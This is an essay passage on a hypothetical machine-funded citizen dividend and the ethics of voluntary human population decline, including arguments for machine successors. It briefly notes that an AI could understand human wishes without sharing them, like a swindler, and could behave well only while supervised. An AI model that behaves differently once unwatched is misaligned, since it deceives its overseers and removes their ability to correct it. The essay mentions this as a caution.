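No historical record could show that the risk is so low. Alaska has paid a dividend every year for 45 years. Even if each year were an independent test, that record would be consistent with an annual risk of about 6%. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 1,900, researchers would need about 5,700 years of payments from similar funds without a cancellation. Even a record that long might not apply to Marc, because all existing funds operate in economies that need workers. The protection score therefore relies mostly on theories about power, with history as a rough guide.

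The dilution score depends heavily on who can claim from the fund. If only people can claim, the government would have decades to respond, as in the projection with a large-family group, but if digital minds can claim equally, copying is so fast that the score is close to zero. This is the only score that a clause in the fund's founding law could change completely, provided later lawmakers kept the clause.

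The births score has the widest range because the fund would pay parents many times more per child than any benefit that researchers have studied, and nobody would have a career to interrupt. The data can't show whether people would have four children each or one. If the fund held children's dividends in trust, the evidence from existing welfare states would be more relevant, and that evidence points towards the lower end of the range.

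An average score could hide a failure on one test, and a single failure can end the arrangement. A fund with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests would have only a 41% chance of passing them all. But the tests aren't independent, because low birth rates prevent shares from being diluted, while rapid population growth creates more voters who want the payments to continue. The combined probability therefore can't be calculated from the separate scores.

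## Whether a voluntary decline would be a loss

If Marc and everyone he knows are content and free to have children, but still have too few to replace themselves, it isn't obvious that anyone has lost anything. Scoring the fund on births counts that outcome as a failure.

### Whether anyone has a complaint

If Marc could have had a daughter and chose not to, no daughter exists who is missing out on life. If an act is wrong only when it wrongs someone, then neither Marc nor ten million people who make the same choice have done anything wrong.

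In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, to assess four objections to extinction: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would end, existing people would suffer or die, and existing people would suffer psychologically. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Neither would apply to a decline that left everyone comfortable and content.

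Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in such theories rules out a possible person's claim to exist. Such a claim would have to be weak, though, since even couples with ten children forgo countless possible others. A better reply is that something can be bad without wronging anyone. If a language dies because its last speakers prefer another, nobody has been wronged, but many people would still think something valuable had been lost.

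The last generations would exist and live with the effects of the decline, so they could complain about it. Machines could feed and nurse the last old people, but the last child might grow up without playmates and never find a partner. Her parents could answer that she would otherwise never have lived. Couples who chose not to have children couldn't give that answer, because she would have existed whatever they did, and their choices left her alone. Still, it is hard to believe that strangers have a duty to have children to keep her company. Her complaint would be serious only if her life went very badly.

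### Adding up the missing lives

On the total view in population ethics, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in every life, including future ones. If each generation is two thirds the size of the last, all the generations after Marc's together contain twice as many people as his own, because 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. If the population held steady for a thousand generations, or about 30,000 years, they would contain a thousand times as many. The decline would therefore mean 99.8% fewer future lives.

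A higher dividend wouldn't make up for this. Suppose a life on $40,000 a year is worth 10 units and each doubling of income adds 1 unit. If the next generation is a third smaller and the dividend rises to $60,000, each life is worth about 10.6 units, but the generation's total value falls by 29%.

The problem with the total view is that it would also justify extreme dilution. With the same invented values, a billion residents on $400 a year would have lives worth 3.4 units each, and their total well-being would be more than thirty times that of ten million residents on $40,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the limiting case, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, the repugnant conclusion.

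Most people's dismay at extinction doesn't seem to come from adding up the good and bad in people's lives either. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, points out that the end of humanity would also end torture, oppression and pain, so it wouldn't obviously make the total worse, yet few people would calculate the total before feeling horrified. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, suspects that they have assumed life is good on balance. Either way, their reaction is weak evidence for the total view.

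### Valuing humanity for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts the total view with the idea that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake. If so, sustaining humanity is the appropriate response, much as preserving a great forest is.

The two views differ on when the loss occurs. On the total view, it begins with the first missing generation, and each later one adds to it. If humanity itself is what matters, a fall from eight billion people to a hundred million may be a small loss as long as they carry on, and nearly all the loss comes with extinction. A government that held the second view could wait centuries before acting, though a disaster could more easily destroy a smaller population.

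In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the value of its surroundings. If Earth has the only sentient life in the universe, the end of that life might be the end of all value.

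Something can be important in this sense without being good. Kahane notes that even pessimists who think life's value is negative can accept the premise that it has value. A more awkward problem is that machines could also be sentient, conscious and rational. If those properties make humans valuable, they would make such machines valuable too.

Lavazza and Vilaça accept this. They propose building humanoid robots to inherit humanity's value if climate change or an incurable virus threatens to wipe out humanity. They see some point even in successors without consciousness, which could preserve human knowledge for any visitors from other worlds, although these successors would not enjoy any of it themselves.

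Their proposal is a last resort for a species in danger, not a reason for contented people to stop having children. But the reasoning behind it can't explain why human heirs would be better than equally conscious machines. Anyone who thinks human heirs would be better has to value humans in particular, as parents value their own child and wouldn't exchange it for a cleverer one. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks it likely that our descendants will eventually face a conflict between partial duties, which favor continuing the species, and an impartial duty to end it.

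### Machine heirs

Robin Hanson thinks it is a mistake to treat AI systems as rivals to our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he defines "genes" as whatever parts of a person code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. He argues that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. People are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, art and law, and these systems will tend to pass them on to the systems they build. He concludes that AI systems are literally our descendants, and that fighting them because they seem strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

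Hanson uses the analogy of a ban on leaving Earth, imposed because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. The analogy works as an argument against such a ban, and Hanson was answering people who fear that AI will kill everyone. But like Moravec's comparison of robots to children, it is not a reason to do without human descendants.

Evolutionary success is also a poor guide to what is good, because selection favours whatever multiplies. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that unchecked competition would tend to produce "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. They would keep sight, memory and communication, which any successful being needs. Things such as children's laughter, family farms and particular languages would probably disappear unless someone deliberately protected them.

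A gentler argument for accepting machines as humanity's heirs imagines a comfortable decline. Games and artificial friends come to suit each person so well that other people, who have needs of their own, seem tiresome. Humans die out happily and leave behind AI systems that have learned everything people ever wanted. According to this argument, these systems would continue humanity as well as biological children would, since children also replace their parents.

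An AI system can understand people's wishes without sharing them, as a skilled swindler does. A long record of good behaviour under human supervision wouldn't show what the system would do after the last supervisor died. Many people want grandchildren, so a machine that faithfully carried on their values would have some reason to favour humanity's survival.

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, would welcome the end of humanity. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species and are also terrible to one another. He thinks much of this cruelty, including rape and child abuse, comes from evolution, so education won't remove it. He considers art and science worth keeping, but argues that once we can build machines that carry them on without our vices, we should do so and then "exit, stage left".

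Dietrich responds at length to the objection that machines with a purely scientific outlook might feel no awe, and so create no art or profound science. He argues that they would still face the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness seems impossible to explain, and that these problems would fill them with wonder.

Dietrich's inference that evolved behavior is incurable is weaker. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the late Middle Ages, far too quickly for genetic change to be the main reason. The environmental argument doesn't require extinction, since a much smaller population could leave most of the land to wildlife. Dietrich also relies on the machines being conscious. If they weren't, humans would have given up their place to things that can't benefit from it.

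Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that if artificial creatures could have better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. The argument does not assume that humans are wicked. The total view would support this replacement whenever the creatures' combined well-being exceeded ours. Anyone who uses that view to argue against humanity ending through childlessness therefore has to accept that enough happy machines could make up for it.

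Duvenaud responds to such proposals by arguing that people should stay in control. If a machine future is better, he argues, people can choose to build it once they have had time to think about it. Wiblin objected that people might instead ignore the welfare of AI minds forever. Duvenaud thought that handing over control wouldn't reliably protect AI minds either, because AI systems competing with one another might well create and mistreat AI slaves of their own.

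Duvenaud also thinks that people who say they don't mind who runs the Earth in a thousand years would care more if they pictured the steps. They have children, who will have children, so on what day does someone kill or replace their descendants? This is a good question about conquest, but a voluntary decline is harder to object to because it has no such day.

### Living without successors

So far we have assumed that everyone is content. Scheffler gives a reason to doubt this. He uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. In one of his thought experiments, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one else will be born.

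Scheffler expects many activities would then seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers would have few future patients to help. Writers would lose their future readers, and people who maintain a tradition or work for the survival of their nation would know they were going to fail. Even music and good food might lose some of their appeal, because people may understand a good life as one with a place in a continuing human history. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own survival.

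The novel's British government wins support by promising "freedom from fear, freedom from want, freedom from boredom", much as Marc's fund might. The government struggles to keep the third promise, and people become so apathetic that the state has to encourage sex in case fertility returns.

One could object that James's characters are reacting to a shock, and that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would accept it, as we accept our own deaths. Scheffler finds this hard to believe and thinks such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start, but nobody has evidence either way.

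Timmerman replies that people could turn to other projects. Most careers and hobbies mainly benefit people already alive, and someone who gave up cancer research could find equally meaningful work helping them. In one example, a sculptor carves ice for a single evening's exhibition, with no photographs allowed. Even if she learns that humanity is infertile, her guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no good reason for her to value it less. People might still be right to lament humanity's end, even if it made nobody's life worse overall.

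Timmerman's reply is persuasive about single projects, but less so about a country where machines do the useful work. Marc can't switch from cancer research to nursing there, because machines do both. Raising children and passing on a culture may be among the few projects in which people still matter, and these projects depend most on successors.

Because a decline would be slow, Scheffler's argument would not apply fully until near the end. Concern about the future might then lead people to have more children, which the infertile characters in the novel can't do. Or apathy might lower births further, as it lowers interest in sex in the novel.

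### Whether people really chose it

The claim that nobody is wronged depends on the choice being free. At 25, Marc expects to have children some day. But every evening, a game designed to hold his attention appeals to him more than going out to meet someone. At 45 he has no children, though he never decided against having them. If he played for four hours an evening, he spent about 29,000 hours on the game over those twenty years, nearly three times what the earlier example allowed for raising a child.

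Duvenaud describes a similar trap in online video, where voluntary clicks lead to a result that neither viewers nor makers would endorse. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait. Its makers know it is poor, but they lose their audience if they make something better.

Influence alone can't make a choice unfree, since Haredi parents and matchmakers also influence how many children people have. Whether a choice is free depends more on whether people know about the influence, can easily escape it, and would still approve of their choice if they understood how they came to make it. Surveys in many rich countries find that people want about two children on average, more than they have. People can say they want children in a survey without having to raise them, so the answers may overstate the wish, but they suggest that being content from day to day is different from having the family one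 wanted.

Payments raise a different problem. The other residents would gain by paying Marc to stay childless, as long as they paid less than the $3.4 million a child could draw from the fund. An offer of $1 million would be a strong temptation, but he would be no worse off for refusing if he could keep his $40,000 a year. Suppose instead that the government cuts everyone's dividend to $20,000 and offers the other $20,000 only to people without children. A childless resident still receives $40,000 a year, but a parent now pays a $20,000 penalty.

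Real programmes have combined offers with threats. During India's state of emergency in the 1970s, officials sterilised more than eight million people in a single year. They paid many of those they sterilised, but also threatened people with the loss of jobs, housing or rations.

Any rule for paying out children's dividends either rewards parents or leaves them with the cost of raising children, so no rule is neutral about births. As a reasonable minimum, anyone should be able to afford to raise a child without a bonus, and to live decently without accepting money to remain childless.

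### An ending nobody wanted

People can also choose freely and end up with a result none of them wants. Suppose a country has a million couples. Each would rather have one child than two, because a second would take up time and freedom they value at 10 units. Each places a value of 100 units on living in a society that will continue. One couple's second child makes almost no difference to whether society continues, so every couple has one child. The population halves each generation, and after twenty generations, or about six hundred years, roughly one couple is left. If every couple had had two children, each couple would have been 90 units better off.

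Good advice wouldn't solve this. Duvenaud warns that even if AI advisers help everyone foresee a bad outcome, people may still fail to coordinate to prevent it. An adviser loyal to one couple would correctly tell them to have one child, even though the population would shrink if every couple did the same.

A payment could solve this problem. Suppose the government taxes every couple 11 units and pays 11 units to each couple that has a second child. A second child now leaves a couple 1 unit better off, so every couple has one. The tax and the payment cancel out, and everyone gets the 90 units. A couple who wanted only one child would pay the tax without receiving the payment. That puts some pressure on them, but far less than a law requiring two children would. Some couples could have none if others had three or four.

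Now suppose that couples value a continuing society at only 5 units. Each couple still has one child, but they would be worse off if everyone had two, so they would vote against the scheme. The two countries would have identical birth statistics, even though only couples in the second have the outcome they prefer. Low births alone therefore can't show that people have consented to the end of their society. A vote on the scheme would be better evidence.

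Even a vote on whether to let the population decline would include only the people alive at the time. Humanity would last for centuries even at one child per couple, so the first generation could reasonably leave the effort of raising the birth rate to the next, which could do the same. Humanity could die out this way even if every generation wanted it to continue, because none before the last would have to see itself as the one that ended it.

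### What each view asks of a dividend

| What matters | Are satisfied recipients enough? | What else an arrangement must do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints of people who actually exist | Yes, if their choices were free | Look after the last generations |
| Total well-being | No | Keep good lives coming, whether human or artificial |
| Humanity for its own sake | No | Keep enough people who are able and willing to continue |
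| Consciousness and reason | No | Leave successors of some kind, possibly machines |
| Projects that need successors | Only if people stay satisfied when they know the end is near | Give people a future they can believe in |

On every view except the first, the fund could pay everyone in full and still fail. Even on the first view, people's satisfaction counts for less if it comes from manipulation or if they would all have preferred a different collective result.

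A government that can't decide between these views still has a reason to keep its population from dying out. Nobody could reverse that if it proved to be a mistake, whereas a surviving population could still choose to end later. Keeping this option open would take far fewer than ten million people and need not cost much. A stable population of one million who live to 80 has about 12,500 births a year. If the machines still produced $400 billion a year, a bonus of $500,000 for every birth would take less than 2% of it, though people would still have to want the children.
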